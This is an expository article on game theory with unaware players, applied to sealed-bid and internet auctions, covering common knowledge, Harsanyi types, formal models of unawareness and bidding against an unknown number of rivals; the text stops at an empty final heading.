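# Unaware players in games and internet auctions: analysing and designing auctions whose structure is not common knowledge

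## What equilibrium analysis assumes that players know

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Economists apply it to auctions, where a bidder's best offer depends on the offers that rivals are likely to make, and sellers use the results to choose their rules. Nearly all of this work assumes that participants know who is taking part, what each of them can do, and what outcomes their actions lead to. Since the mid-2000s, a smaller literature has studied unaware players, who do not have some of these possibilities in mind at all. A bidder in a large internet auction may well never have thought of a particular rival, timing tactic or feature of the object on sale.

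The ordinary theory comes first here, because the work on unaware players keeps most of it.

### Games, strategies and equilibrium

Theorists represent a game with sequential moves as a game tree, a diagram that starts at a single point and branches at every move. Each point corresponds to a history, the sequence of moves that leads to it, and each complete path from start to finish is one way the game could go. Each complete path ends with a payoff for each player, a number that measures how much that player likes the result. Theorists treat chance as an extra player, "nature", that moves with fixed probabilities and has no payoffs.

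Players do not always see what others have done. An information set groups together the points in a game that a player cannot tell apart when choosing a move, so the player must make the same choice at all of them. A bidder who cannot see a rival's sealed bid has a single information set that covers every bid the rival could have made. A strategy specifies a move, or a lottery over moves, for each of the player's information sets, including those that play may never reach.

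*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) uses a simple game as its example throughout. Player A moves first and goes either down or across. Down ends the game and gives each player a payoff of 1. If A goes across, player B sees this and also chooses down or across. Down then gives A 2 and B 3, while across gives A 0 and B 2.

A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only their own. "A goes across, B goes down" is one. If A switched, A would get 1 instead of 2; if B switched, B would get 2 instead of 3. In another, less convincing equilibrium, A goes down and B plans to go across. A would get 0 instead of 1 by switching, and B would gain nothing by switching because B never gets to move. Halpern and Rêgo point out that B would not want to go across if B did get to move, and stricter notions, such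 as sequential equilibrium, exclude cases of this kind.

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game in which each player has finitely many plans has at least one equilibrium, provided players may randomize. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) describes an equilibrium as a steady state of play in which each player holds correct beliefs about what the others are doing and responds as well as possible. Halpern also repeats the familiar doubts that, in a game played only once, players have no way to know which of several equilibria to expect, and that even when there is only one, it is unclear how they would form correct beliefs.

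Those doubts concern what others *will* do, but unawareness causes an earlier problem by limiting what a player thinks others *can* do. Suppose player A has never thought of B's move down. A expects that going across will lead B to go across too, which leaves A with 0. So A goes down and each player gets 1, although payoffs of 2 and 3 were available. A has calculated correctly, but the better equilibrium requires A to count on a move that A cannot contemplate.

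### Common knowledge

Equilibrium analysis rules this case out by assuming that the game is common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

An old puzzle from distributed computing shows why the endless chain matters. In the version that Halpern (2002) discusses in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, two generals camp on separate hilltops above an enemy. They win only if both attack at once, and they can communicate only through a messenger who may get lost. The first general sends word to attack at dawn. When the message arrives, the second general knows the plan, but the first does not know that it arrived. If the second sends an acknowledgement and it arrives, the first knows, but the second does not know that the acknowledgement got through. Each successful trip adds one more level of "A knows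 that B knows", but no number of trips produces common knowledge. Halpern and Yoram Moses proved in 1990 that a coordinated attack requires common knowledge, so the generals never attack.

In Ariel Rubinstein's email game (1989), two players each choose between two actions, one of which pays only in a certain state of the world and only if both choose it. If it is common knowledge that this state holds, choosing that action together is an equilibrium. In Rubinstein's game, the players instead learn about the state through automatic emails that sometimes get lost. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) present Rubinstein's result that if the first player takes the other action when that state does not hold, then in equilibrium both players always take it, however many messages arrive. Equilibrium predictions can therefore change sharply when common knowledge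 is replaced by something that seems very close to it.

Equilibrium analysis assumes that players know every component of a game's formal description. Halpern and Rêgo list these components, following a standard textbook definition.

| Component | What all players commonly know | In the small game |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Who takes part | A and B |
| Moves | What anyone can do | Down or across |
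| Histories | Which sequences of moves can occur | Down; across then down; across then across |
| Order | Who moves after each history | A, then B if A went across |
| Chance | How likely each of nature's moves is | No chance moves |
| Information sets | What each player can tell apart when moving | B sees A's move |
| Payoffs | What each player gets at the end of every path | 1 and 1; 2 and 3; 0 and 2 |

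Common knowledge of the game does not include the strategies that the players will choose, and the conditions under which they would reach an equilibrium are a separate question. For games with more than two players, for instance, *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023) mentions a justification that also requires the players' beliefs about each other to be common knowledge and to be consistent with a common prior, meaning one probability distribution that they all start from.

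The assumption is also hard to avoid. Dekel and Gul observe in *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory* that defining common knowledge requires a model of the environment, with a list of possible states, that is itself common knowledge among the players. Later theorists have weakened the assumption without quite removing it. In *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms* (2026), the players need common knowledge only of particular features of what the others have in mind about payoffs, but the families of possibilities from which those features come are still assumed to be commonly known.

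### Harsanyi's types

Of the assumptions in the table, common knowledge of payoffs seems the least believable. People rarely know exactly what others want, and in large systems some users seem to want things that no modeller would have guessed. Halpern's *Computer Science and Game Theory* (2008) gives the example of Gnutella, a file-sharing network where sharing files brought a user no files in return and some risk of a lawsuit. The usual analysis would predict that nobody shared. Almost 70 percent of users shared nothing, but the top 1 percent of hosts supplied nearly half of all responses.

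In the late 1960s, John Harsanyi showed how to model such ignorance as a random draw. Each player has one of several types. A type, according to Econlib, is a set of possible preferences together with the probabilities that the player places on the other players' types. Types have to include beliefs as well as preferences because B's choice may depend on what B thinks A thinks. Nature draws the types at the start, and each player learns only their own, but the list of possible types and their distribution are common knowledge. This turns a game with unknown payoffs into an ordinary game that begins with a chance move, so Nash equilibrium still applies.

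In the small game, player A has a well-defined best move even without knowing B's payoffs. Suppose A is unsure whether B gets 3 or only 1 from going down, and let *q* be the probability of 3. Nature draws B's type and shows it to B alone. If A goes across, the type that gets 3 goes down, which gives A 2. The type that gets 1 goes across to get 2 instead, which gives A 0. Going across is therefore worth 2*q* to A on average, while going down gives A 1 for certain, so A should go across whenever *q* is above one half.

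A could do this sum only because A knew of both of B's possible payoffs and both of B's moves. Harsanyi's method replaces "I don't know which" with probabilities over a set of alternatives, and somebody has to supply that set. If A has never thought of B's move down, A has no branch to attach a probability to. A cannot even give the move a probability of zero, since that would require having it in mind. Halpern and Rêgo start from the point that all the techniques descended from Harsanyi's assume that players are at least aware of every possible move.

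A game that is too large to draw poses a separate and milder difficulty than unawareness. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) includes an exercise about a buyer and a seller in which drawing the transformed game is no longer practical once a parameter reaches 100. One can still reason about the game's equilibria because its description determines every branch. An unaware player doesn't have such a description.

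### Two sealed-bid auctions

Auction theory is one of the most successful applications of Harsanyi's method. In the basic setting, a seller has one indivisible object, and each of *n* bidders places a value on it. Values are private when a bidder's value does not depend on what the other bidders know. Private values are also independent, as defined in *Overheads for Chapter 13 (Auctions) of Games and Information* (Rasmusen 2006), if a bidder's own value carries no information about anyone else's. A bidder's value is the bidder's type. Nature draws the values, each bidder sees only their own, and the number of bidders and the distribution of values are common knowledge.

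Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bid wins. The winner pays their own bid in a first-price auction and the highest losing bid in a second-price auction.

In a second-price auction, bidding one's value is a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any other bid whatever the rivals do. The proof does not rely on equilibrium. Let *v* be the bidder's value and *m* the highest rival bid. A winner pays *m*, so winning is worth *v* − *m*, and the bidder's own bid decides only whether they win. Bidding more than *v* changes the outcome only if *m* lies between *v* and the bid, and the bidder then wins an object for more than it is worth to them. Bidding less than *v* changes the outcome only if *m* lies between the bid and *v*, and the bidder then loses an object they could have won at a profit.

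In a first-price auction, bidding one's value guarantees a profit of zero, so bidders shade their bids downwards. By how much depends on the competition. Take values that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and suppose that every rival bids the fraction (*n* − 1)/*n* of their value. A bid of *b* then beats a given rival if that rival's value is below *nb*/(*n* − 1), and it beats all *n* − 1 of them with probability

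(*nb*/(*n* − 1))^(*n* − 1).

The bidder wants to maximize this probability times the profit *v* − *b*. Leaving out the constants, that means maximizing (*v* − *b*) × *b*^(*n* − 1). Setting the derivative to zero gives *b* = (*n* − 1)(*v* − *b*), and hence

*b* = ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *v*.

If rivals shade their bids by this fraction, a bidder's best reply is to do the same, so the rule is an equilibrium. Each bidder offers half their value when there are two bidders, two thirds when there are three, and nine tenths when there are ten.

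The two formats bring the seller the same income on average. With three bidders, three random points divide the interval from 0 to 1 into four gaps of equal average length, so the lowest value averages 1/4, the middle one 1/2 and the highest 3/4. The second-price auction earns the middle value, which averages 1/2. The first-price auction earns two thirds of the highest value, which also averages 1/2. For *n* bidders both averages are (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1). In a single auction, the two formats can bring quite different incomes. If the values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the seller earns 0.60 under first-price rules and 0.80 under second-price rules. If they are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, the seller earns 0.60 under first-price rules and 0.30 under second-price rules.

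The second-price bid depends on much less common knowledge than the first-price bid. A second-price bidder needs to know only the rule and their own value. A first-price bidder also needs to know the number of bidders (*n*), the distribution of values and how rivals will bid, and has to trust that the others are working from the same facts. In a first-price auction, a bidder with a value of 0.9 should bid 0.60 against two rivals and 0.81 against nine.

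### Halpern's problem

In internet auctions, bidders often don't know the number *n*. Halpern's *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* lists this among several shortcomings of the equilibrium concept that a computer scientist would notice. The concept assumes that all the players, and every move that can be made in every situation, are common knowledge, which Halpern calls "not always reasonable" in large auctions played over the internet. Halpern's lecture slides of the same title add that in auctions in large networks "you may not be aware of who the bidders are". Halpern gives no data on actual auctions. The claim rests on how open such auctions are, and its importance depends on how much a bidder would change their bid if they knew about the missing rivals.

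In a 2002 paper that grew out of an invited talk at a conference in Bilbao in 2000, Halpern discussed what the rules of a distributed internet auction must cover, including a computer that fails halfway through sending a bid, bidders on slow lines, winners who do not pay, and bidders who pretend that a message never reached them. These are gaps in the designer's specification, and Halpern did not discuss bidders who are unaware of other bidders.

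Halpern's work with Rêgo filled this gap, although its examples are not about auctions: customers who do not realize that they can complain, an army facing a weapon it has never imagined, and investors who have not heard of a hedging strategy. Its conclusion is general enough to cover auctions. In large games with many participants, Halpern and Rêgo write, players will "almost certainly not be aware of all agents", and they could easily be unaware of some available moves. They also describe a large, geographically scattered game in which each player deals only with neighbours and knows that there are others further away, but not exactly who they are. An internet bidder is in a similar position. Halpern and Rêgo suspected that a straightforward extension of their model would handle such a game, but they had not worked out the details.

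## How being unaware differs from being uncertain

An internet bidder who does not know exactly who the rivals are, or does not know everything about the object, could be in one of several positions, and each needs a different analysis. Suppose a house comes up for auction and a neighbour may hold a right of way, a legal right to walk across its garden. The house is worth 100 (in thousands of pounds) to each of four bidders if nobody has such a right and 80 if the neighbour does.

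Ada is uncertain. She knows the right of way may exist and puts its chance at one in four, so the house is worth 95 to her on average. If she could learn nothing about the garden from her rivals' bids, 95 is also her best bid in a second-price auction. Harsanyi's method fully covers her case, as it does that of a bidder who assigns a probability to each possible number of rivals.

Ben has a false belief. He has thought about a right of way and is wrongly sure that there is none. He bids 100.

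Cara is unaware. The possibility of a right of way has never occurred to her, so she has no opinion on whether one exists, and she bids 100 as well.

Dan has not thought of a right of way either, but he suspects that old houses come with problems he has not thought of. This is awareness of unawareness. He might bid 93 instead of 100, though he could not say which problem the 7 is meant to cover.

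The Unawareness Project, run by the economist Burkhard Schipper at the University of California, Davis, calls questions like Ada's "known unknowns" and questions like Cara's "unknown unknowns". Economists already distinguish risk, where people can attach probabilities to the possibilities, from ambiguity, where they have all the possibilities in mind but struggle to attach probabilities. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) adds a further step, unawareness, where people do not even have all the possibilities in mind. Ada would still be uncertain, as the term is used here, if she could not settle on a probability.

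Everyday English blurs these distinctions, because "unaware" often means "ignorant". Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, use the example of a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of AIDS, meaning that the doctor did not foresee such a disease. A doctor who had heard the word but could not explain it would know there was something she did not know. Similarly, a bidder who reads "subject to an easement" in a listing without understanding it is uncertain about the house, not unaware.

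A person can be in two of these positions at once. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, describes an investor who wrongly believes he knows that a firm is profitable, partly because he has never thought of the kind of fraud the firm is committing. Ben could be in a similar position if he checked the official register, found no right of way and stopped there, never thinking that a neighbour might acquire one through long use. He would then be aware of the right of way, mistaken about it, and unaware of the reason for his mistake.

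### Conditions on unawareness

Economists usually represent knowledge with a state space, written Ω. Each state is a complete description of one way things could be, and an event is the set of states in which some fact holds. If *E* is the event that the neighbour has a right of way, K(*E*) is the set of states in which the bidder knows this, and U(*E*) is the set of states in which she is unaware of it. Putting ¬ before an event gives the set of all other states, so ¬K(*E*) is the set of states in which she does not know *E*. *A* ⊆ *B* means that whenever *A* holds, *B* holds too, and ∅ is the empty set, an event that never happens.

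| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | If she is unaware of something, she does not know it, and she does not know that she does not know it | U(*E*) ⊆ ¬K(*E*) and U(*E*) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(*E*)) |
| KU introspection | She never knows of a specific thing that she is unaware of it | K(U(*E*)) = ∅ |
| AU introspection | If she is unaware of something, she is also unaware of being unaware of it | U(*E*) ⊆ U(U(*E*)) |
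| Symmetry | She is unaware of something exactly when she is unaware of its opposite | U(*E*) = U(¬*E*) |

Dekel and colleagues defend the second condition by contradiction. If Cara knew that she was unaware of the right of way, she would be unaware of it. But knowing this would bring the right of way to mind, and then she would be aware of it. Dan does not violate the condition, because he knows only that he has missed something, not what it is.

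Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini, who began this line of work in economics in 1994, turned the first condition into a definition: a person is unaware of something if she does not know it and does not know that she does not know it. Holliday objects that this definition misclassifies Ben. Ben does not know that the garden is free of rights of way, since it isn't. He also does not know that he does not know, since he thinks he does. The definition therefore counts him as unaware of something he is sure about. The objection matters for the study of auctions, where overconfident bidders are presumably common. It leaves plausibility as a condition that all unaware people meet, though others may meet it too.

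### Why one state space is not enough

The ordinary theory of knowledge includes a further rule called negative introspection, under which anyone who does not know something knows that she does not know it. This rule fails for unaware people. Dekel and colleagues give an example from the economist Oliver Hart, who had not foreseen that city regulations could forbid the driveway he had planned for his house. Hart did not know about the regulations, and he did not know that he did not know about them. Several theorists therefore dropped negative introspection and kept the rest of the state-space model, hoping that it would then represent unawareness.

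Dekel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story about Sherlock Holmes's assistant Watson, who fails to draw a conclusion from the silence of a dog and a cat. The house example has the same structure. Suppose there are three states, in which the garden has a right of way, a shared drain under the lawn, or neither. If there is a right of way, Cara sees the neighbour cross the garden during her visit and realises that it exists. If there is a drain, she sees its cover and realises that the drain exists. If there is neither, she sees nothing and concludes nothing, because it does not occur to her that either problem would have left a sign. The model represents this by leaving all three states possible for her.

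In the third state Cara does not know that there is a right of way, and she does not know that she does not know it, which looks like unawareness. However, this is the only state in which she is unaware of the right of way, so in this model "Cara is unaware of the right of way" and "the garden has neither problem" are the same event. Cara does not know in any state that the garden has neither problem. She knows whatever is true in every state, so she knows that she does not know this. By the first condition, she is therefore aware of the event that the garden has neither problem. That event is her own unawareness of the right of way, so she is aware of being unaware of it, and AU introspection fails.

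The problem is general. The four-step proof uses only the first three conditions in the table and one property of knowledge, called necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, which means that she always knows whatever is true in every state.

1. Suppose that Cara is unaware of *E*. By AU introspection she is unaware of being unaware of it: U(*E*) ⊆ U(U(*E*)).
2. Plausibility applies to any event, including the event U(*E*). So she does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of *E*: U(U(*E*)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(*E*))).
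3. By KU introspection she never knows that she is unaware of *E*. "She does not know that she is unaware of *E*" is therefore true in every state: ¬K(U(*E*)) = Ω.
4. Putting these together, U(*E*) ⊆ ¬K(Ω). Whenever she is unaware of *E*, she fails to know something that is true in every state. By necessitation this never happens, so U(*E*) = ∅.

No bidder in such a model is ever unaware of anything, and giving up necessitation does not help much. Dekel and colleagues show that if bidders still know everything that follows from what they know, a bidder who is unaware of one thing knows nothing at all. They also try a very weak replacement for necessitation, under which a bidder who has a right of way in mind at least knows that "there is a right of way" implies "there is a right of way". A bidder who is unaware of one thing is then unaware of everything and knows nothing.

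They trace the result to two assumptions in the ordinary model. The first is that every statement is either true or false in every state, including states that exist only in a bidder's mind. The second is that if two statements are true in exactly the same states, a bidder who knows or is aware of one also knows or is aware of the other. Economists use states to describe both the world as the analyst sees it and the world as the bidder sees it. If the bidder has never thought of a right of way, her description should not include one.

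### Models that allow unawareness

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern had published a model that avoids the problem ten years earlier, in 1988. As Schipper (2014) explains in *Awareness*, a handbook chapter, they attach to each state a list of the sentences that a person has in mind there. A person implicitly knows a sentence if it is true in every state that she considers possible. She explicitly knows it if it is also on her list:

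explicit knowledge = implicit knowledge + awareness.

"It is raining or it isn't" and "there is a right of way or there isn't" are both true in every state. Cara explicitly knows only the first, because no sentence about rights of way is on her list. Step 3 of the proof no longer causes a problem, because a sentence can be true in every state without her having it in mind.

The model puts almost no restrictions on the lists. Usually a person is assumed to have a sentence in mind exactly when she has each of its basic parts in mind, but Schipper suggests that lists sensitive to order could describe buyers who look only at the first few results of an online search. He knew of nobody who had tried this. He has reservations about implicit knowledge, since in this model Cara implicitly knows that she is unaware of the right of way. He compares this to Isaac Newton claiming to know the theory of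 relativity without being aware of it. The model also describes Cara only from outside, because she would learn about rights of way if she saw it written down.

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, used several state spaces instead of one. They arrange them in a lattice, an ordering from poorer to richer descriptions in which any two spaces have a smallest space that covers both. Suppose that the seller has a right of way in mind but has never thought of a railway station that might open nearby, while Cara has the station in mind but not the right of way. The lattice then has four spaces:

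- a full space with four states, one for each combination of right of way and station;
- a space with two states, right of way or no right of way, which never mentions a station;
- a space with two states, station or no station, which never mentions a right of way;
- a space with a single state that mentions neither.

Each state in a richer space corresponds to one state in every poorer space below it, and that state leaves out whatever the poorer space cannot describe. Whatever the true state is, the states that Cara considers possible lie in the station space, and those that the seller considers possible lie in the right-of-way space. If Cara correctly thinks that the seller has not heard of the station, she places the seller in the space that mentions neither the station nor the right of way, because she has not heard of the right of way and so cannot think that the seller has.

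In this model the right of way is neither true nor false in the station space. That blocks the proof at step 3, because "Cara does not know that she is unaware of the right of way" is now true only in the states that describe rights of way, not in every state. Step 4 then shows only that if Cara is unaware of the right of way, she does not know "there is a right of way or there isn't", which is what being unaware of it means in the lattice model. Heifetz and colleagues keep all four conditions in the table, as well as necessitation. Halpern and Rêgo proved in 2008 that the lattice can express the same things as the usual version of the list model, so an analyst can choose whichever is more convenient. The lattice is more convenient for games because it contains each person's own view of the situation.

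Holliday keeps a more ordinary set of events and gives up part of plausibility instead. He argues that step 2 confuses events with sentences. An event that is true in every state is the same event however one describes it, so Cara can know it as "it is raining or it isn't" without ever having thought of a right of way. He therefore requires the second half of plausibility only for events that she knows in at least one state. With that change, the other conditions are consistent with real unawareness. The 1998 result is correct, but it rules out only one combination of conditions, not every model with events. In Holliday's model, too, the analyst has to specify what each person has in mind separately from what they know.

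### Is unawareness just probability zero?

A simpler approach would be to drop these models and say that Cara gives the right of way zero probability. Ben does too, and both bid 100. *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2009) quotes a referee who said that many readers of this literature thought unawareness is "often nothing but another name for 0-probability belief".

Schipper replies that giving an event a probability also fixes the probability of its absence. If Ben gives a right of way probability zero, he must give its absence probability one. Cara gives neither a probability. *Unawareness, Beliefs and Games* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2007) therefore treats her probability for the right of way as undefined.

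Being unaware and being uncertain can lead to different choices. Schipper's example is the purchase of a firm that may face a lawsuit, and the same three contracts work for the house. In contract 1, the buyer bears the cost of a right of way. In contract 2, the seller bears it. Contract 3 is the same as contract 2, except that the buyer pays the seller an extra 20 if there is no right of way. These are Schipper's payoffs to the buyer, before the price.

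| | Right of way | No right of way | Buyer does not have it in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract 1 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Contract 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Contract 3 | 100 | 80 | 100 |

To someone who gives the right of way probability *p*, contract 1 is worth 100 − 20*p* on average, contract 2 is worth 100 and contract 3 is worth 80 + 20*p*. Contracts 1 and 3 are worth 20*p* and 20(1 − *p*) less than contract 2. These differences always add up to 20, so they can't both be zero, and nobody who has a probability for the right of way can be indifferent among all three contracts. Ada values them at 95, 100 and 85, and Ben at 100, 100 and 80. Cara, who skims past the clauses, values each at 100. Schipper proves the general version for people who maximize expected utility given what they have in mind. Such a person is unaware of an event exactly when neither the payoffs attached to it nor those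 attached to its opposite affect her choices. If she gives the event probability zero, the payoffs attached to it don't affect her choices, but those attached to its opposite do.

This answers the objection in principle, but only where somebody offers both kinds of clause. In an ordinary house auction every buyer gets contract 1, and the bids don't distinguish Ben from Cara. Adding contract 2 does not help, since Ben and Cara are both indifferent between the two contracts.

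Offering contract 3 may also spoil the test, because a buyer who reads the clause carefully will think of rights of way, perhaps for the first time. Schipper considers a buyer who prefers one contract to a second and the second to a third, but then prefers the third to the first because reading the third brought something new to mind. An observer could infer from this cycle that she had been unaware of something, but not what it was. The cycle should occur only once, because she cannot become unaware again. For the same reason, an experimenter can make a person aware of new possibilities one at a time but has no reliable way to undo this.

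An analyst can still represent Cara's unawareness with zero probabilities by merging all the spaces of the lattice into one and giving probability zero to every state outside the space she has in mind. The right of way and its absence then both get probability zero, and all the probability goes to states whose descriptions include neither. Schipper shows that this predicts the same choices as his own model. It is good enough for forecasting a bid, but Cara could not reason with these probabilities herself, and the analyst still needs the lattice to know which states count as the absence of a right of way.

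The reply depends on the symmetry condition, which not everyone accepts. In an earlier draft of the same paper, Schipper notes that David Ahn and Haluk Ergin allow a person to overlook an event completely without overlooking its opposite, and that in one version of a model by Jing Li, an unaware person acts as if she believed that the event does not happen. Some house buyers are probably like this, never having thought of a right of way but taking it for granted that the garden is private. Such a buyer might well notice a clause charging 20 for a private garden and refuse contract 3, as Ben does. The contracts would then put her in the wrong group.

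A different kind of evidence could still distinguish her from Ben. Holliday predicts that his investor, on learning that such a fraud was possible, would realize that none of his checks had ruled it out. Merely mentioning rights of way could lower the bid of someone who had never thought of them, while Ben, who has already considered them, would want evidence.

### A checklist for the analyst

1. Before asking bidders anything, collect what they raise on their own, such as questions to the seller, searches they pay for and conditions they attach to bids. A bidder who has raised a possibility is not unaware of it. Silence proves much less.
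2. If a bidder has the possibility in mind, ask for odds or offer a bet. Doubt in either direction means uncertainty. A firm answer that the facts contradict is a false belief, and it is worth asking what the answer rests on, because the bidder may be unaware of a way in which it could be wrong.
3. If a bidder has not raised the possibility, look for caution without a stated reason, such as a request for a general guarantee or a discount for "surprises". This suggests awareness of unawareness.
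4. If the stakes justify it, offer one clause that pays off when the possibility is real and another that pays off when it isn't. A bidder who ignores both is probably unaware. A bidder who ignores only the first either gives the possibility probability zero or takes its absence for granted.
5. Mention the possibility last, without giving any evidence for it, and see whether the bid changes. A change suggests that the bidder had not thought of it. This works only once with each bidder.

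## Bidding against an unknown number of rivals

Most internet bidders know they have rivals but seldom know who they are. Lauermann and Speit (2023) point out in *Bidding in Common-Value Auctions with an Unknown Number of Competitors* that eBay shows how many people have placed a bid but not how many are waiting to bid in the last seconds. A bidder who allows for those people is uncertain about how many there are, like Ada in the house auction, so Harsanyi's method applies. The best defence of standard theory against Halpern's complaint about large auctions is that a bidder need not have heard of any particular rival as long as she can put probabilities on how many there are. In a second-price auction with private values, she doesn't need the probabilities either and can simply bid her value.

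### The first-price bid

McAfee and McMillan (1987), in *Auctions with a stochastic number of bidders*, introduced the first-price auction in which the number of bidders is random and nobody observes it. Harstad, Kagel and Levin (1990), in *Equilibrium bid functions for auctions with an uncertain number of bidders*, showed that the equilibrium bid is a weighted average of the equilibrium bids for each known number of bidders.

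To derive it, let *F*(*x*) be the probability that a given rival's value is below *x*, and let *p*ₙ be the probability that a bidder gives to there being *n* bidders, herself included. Suppose that all her rivals follow the same rule *b*, under which higher values lead to higher bids. If she bids *b*(*x*), she beats *n* − 1 rivals when all their values are below *x*, so her overall chance of winning is

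*G*(*x*) = the sum over *n* of *p*ₙ × *F*(*x*)^(*n* − 1).

With a value of *v*, her expected profit is *vG*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)*b*(*x*). In equilibrium she must do best by bidding according to her true value, so the derivative of this profit is zero at *x* = *v*. Her expected payment *G*(*v*)*b*(*v*) therefore rises with *v* at the rate *vG*′(*v*). A bidder with a value of zero pays nothing, so adding up from zero gives

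*G*(*v*)*b*(*v*) = ∫ *xG*′(*x*) d*x*, taken from 0 to *v*.

The same equation holds when everyone knows *n*, with *F*(*x*)^(*n* − 1) in place of *G*(*x*) and the known-number bid *b*ₙ in place of *b*. Since *G* is the sum of those known-number chances, each multiplied by *p*ₙ, the expected payment is the matching sum of known-number payments. Dividing by *G*(*v*) gives

*b*(*v*) = [sum of *p*ₙ × *F*(*v*)^(*n* − 1) × *b*ₙ(*v*)] / [sum of *p*ₙ × *F*(*v*)^(*n* − 1)].

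The weight on the bid for each known number of rivals is the probability of that number times the chance of winning against that many. A bidder pays only when she wins, and she wins more often against few rivals, so small numbers of rivals get more weight than their probabilities alone would give them.

Suppose bidders' values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a bidder with a value of 0.8 thinks the auction is equally likely to have 2 or 5 bidders.

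| Bidders | Her probability | Chance of winning | Known-number bid | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 66% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4096 | 0.64 | 34% |

She bids about 0.48. The simple average of the two bids is 0.52, and bidding as if there were 3.5 bidders would give 0.57.

A bidder must use her own probabilities for the number of bidders, which differ from an outsider's. Zeng (2025) explains in *Identity-Compatible Auctions* that larger auctions contain more bidders, so a bidder should think it more likely than an outsider would that the auction is large. If the seller thinks that 2 and 5 bidders are equally likely, a bidder who starts from the same information should give them probabilities of 2/7 and 5/7. Her bid then rises to about 0.53.

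A bidder who expects more rivals may bid less. If the possible numbers of bidders are 2 and 50 instead of 2 and 5, the bidder who values the item at 0.8 has almost no chance against 49 rivals, so she bids as if she had only one, and her bid falls from 0.48 to 0.40. Leyton-Brown, Tennenholtz and colleagues prove in *Collusion in Unrepeated, First-Price Auctions with an Uncertain Number of Participants* that a higher expected number of bidders does not by itself guarantee higher bids, but that bids do rise if the larger number equals the smaller one plus an independent random number of extra bidders.

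The seller earns the same on average whether or not she announces the number of bidders. In the example, she earns 1/3 on average with two bidders and 2/3 with five, so if she thinks both equally likely, she expects 1/2 either way. Zeng proves this for private values and bidders who care only about average profit, then shows that it can fail when the seller can invent bidders. A seller who announces the number could pose as three extra bidders and raise the offer of a bidder whose value is 0.8 from 0.40 to 0.64. She gains nothing from posing as bidders if she must keep the number hidden. Attitudes to risk also matter. *Not Knowing the Competition* estimates, from sales in two formats, that first-price auctions earned more than ascending ones mainly because bidders were uncertain about who would enter and were moderately risk averse.

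### Objects with one unknown value

Uncertainty about the number of bidders does little harm when values are private. It causes more difficulty when the object has a common value, the same for everybody, and each bidder has only a clue to it. Suppose a seller offers a crate of used phones, worth 1 if the phones work and 0 if they don't, with equal probability, and each bidder forms an impression from the photographs. When the number of bidders is known, winning suggests the crate is worth less than the winner thought, because everyone else had a worse impression. Bidders lower their bids to allow for this effect, called the winner's curse. The curse is weaker for higher bids and does not apply to the highest possible bid, which wins whatever the others have seen.

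When the number of rivals is unknown, winning also gives the bidder information about how many there were. One of Lauermann and Speit's numerical examples fits the phones. Impressions range from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely if the phones work and low values more likely if they don't. The number of rivals follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent arrivals. Suppose the average is nine and better impressions lead to higher bids. The figures are then as follows, before the bidder takes her own impression into account.

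| Impression | Chance of winning if the phones work | Chance of winning if they don't | Average value of the crate, given a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.011 | 0.034 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.50 |

The bidder with the worst impression wins only if nobody else turned up, which doesn't depend on whether the phones work. The bidder with the middle impression is three times as likely to win when the phones don't work. Lauermann and Speit call the better news that comes with winning at a low bid the "winner's blessing".

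When many rivals are likely, competition drives bids close to what the object is worth to a winner. That value falls as a bidder's impression improves from the worst to the middle one, but Lauermann and Speit prove that a bidder with a better impression never bids less. Bids therefore cannot fall with the value, and bidders with different impressions pool on the same bid. Pooling gives them some protection because the auctioneer breaks ties at random. A tied bidder wins more often when few others are tied with her, which tends to happen when the phones work because few bidders then have poor impressions.

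If nearly everyone below the middle made the same bid, those closest to the middle would gain by offering slightly more. So there must be at least two bids, and winning just below the upper one is much better news than winning at it. Bidders with the worst impressions therefore compete to make the highest bid below it. If that upper bid is 0.30, then 0.29 loses to 0.299, which loses to 0.2999, and so on. When bidders may offer any amount, there is no highest bid below 0.30, so no equilibrium exists once the expected number of rivals is large enough.

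Real auctions have a smallest bid increment, such as a penny, which restores an equilibrium. Bidders with poor impressions of the item pool at two bids one increment apart, while those with good impressions bid much as they would if they knew the number of rivals. When the number of bidders follows a Poisson distribution and is large on average, the winner almost always has a good impression, so the pooling hardly affects the price. Lauermann and Speit expect a larger effect when the number could vary widely, for instance when it is either 10 or 100.

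A second-price auction does not avoid the problem. Harstad, Pekeč and Tsetlin (2005), in *Information Aggregation in Auctions with an Unknown Number of Bidders*, study one that is equally likely to have 2 bidders or some larger number. An equilibrium in which bidders with more favourable clues about the object's value bid more exists if the larger number is at most 5, but not if it is 6 or more. They also study large sales in which all winners pay the same price. The price converges on the true value as the sale grows if bidders know that one in four will win, but not if the share of winners might be one in four or one in eight. In their example of the second case, the price ends up either 1/12 too low or 1/24 too high. The seller can correct this by promising to offer twice as many objects if twice as many bids arrive, because bidders then know the share of winners even though they don't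 know how many rivals they have.

Standard theory gives answers for auctions with an unknown number of rivals, though some of them are awkward. Every bidder in these models considers all the possible numbers of rivals, and the difficulty is in solving the game.

### The distribution of the highest rival bid

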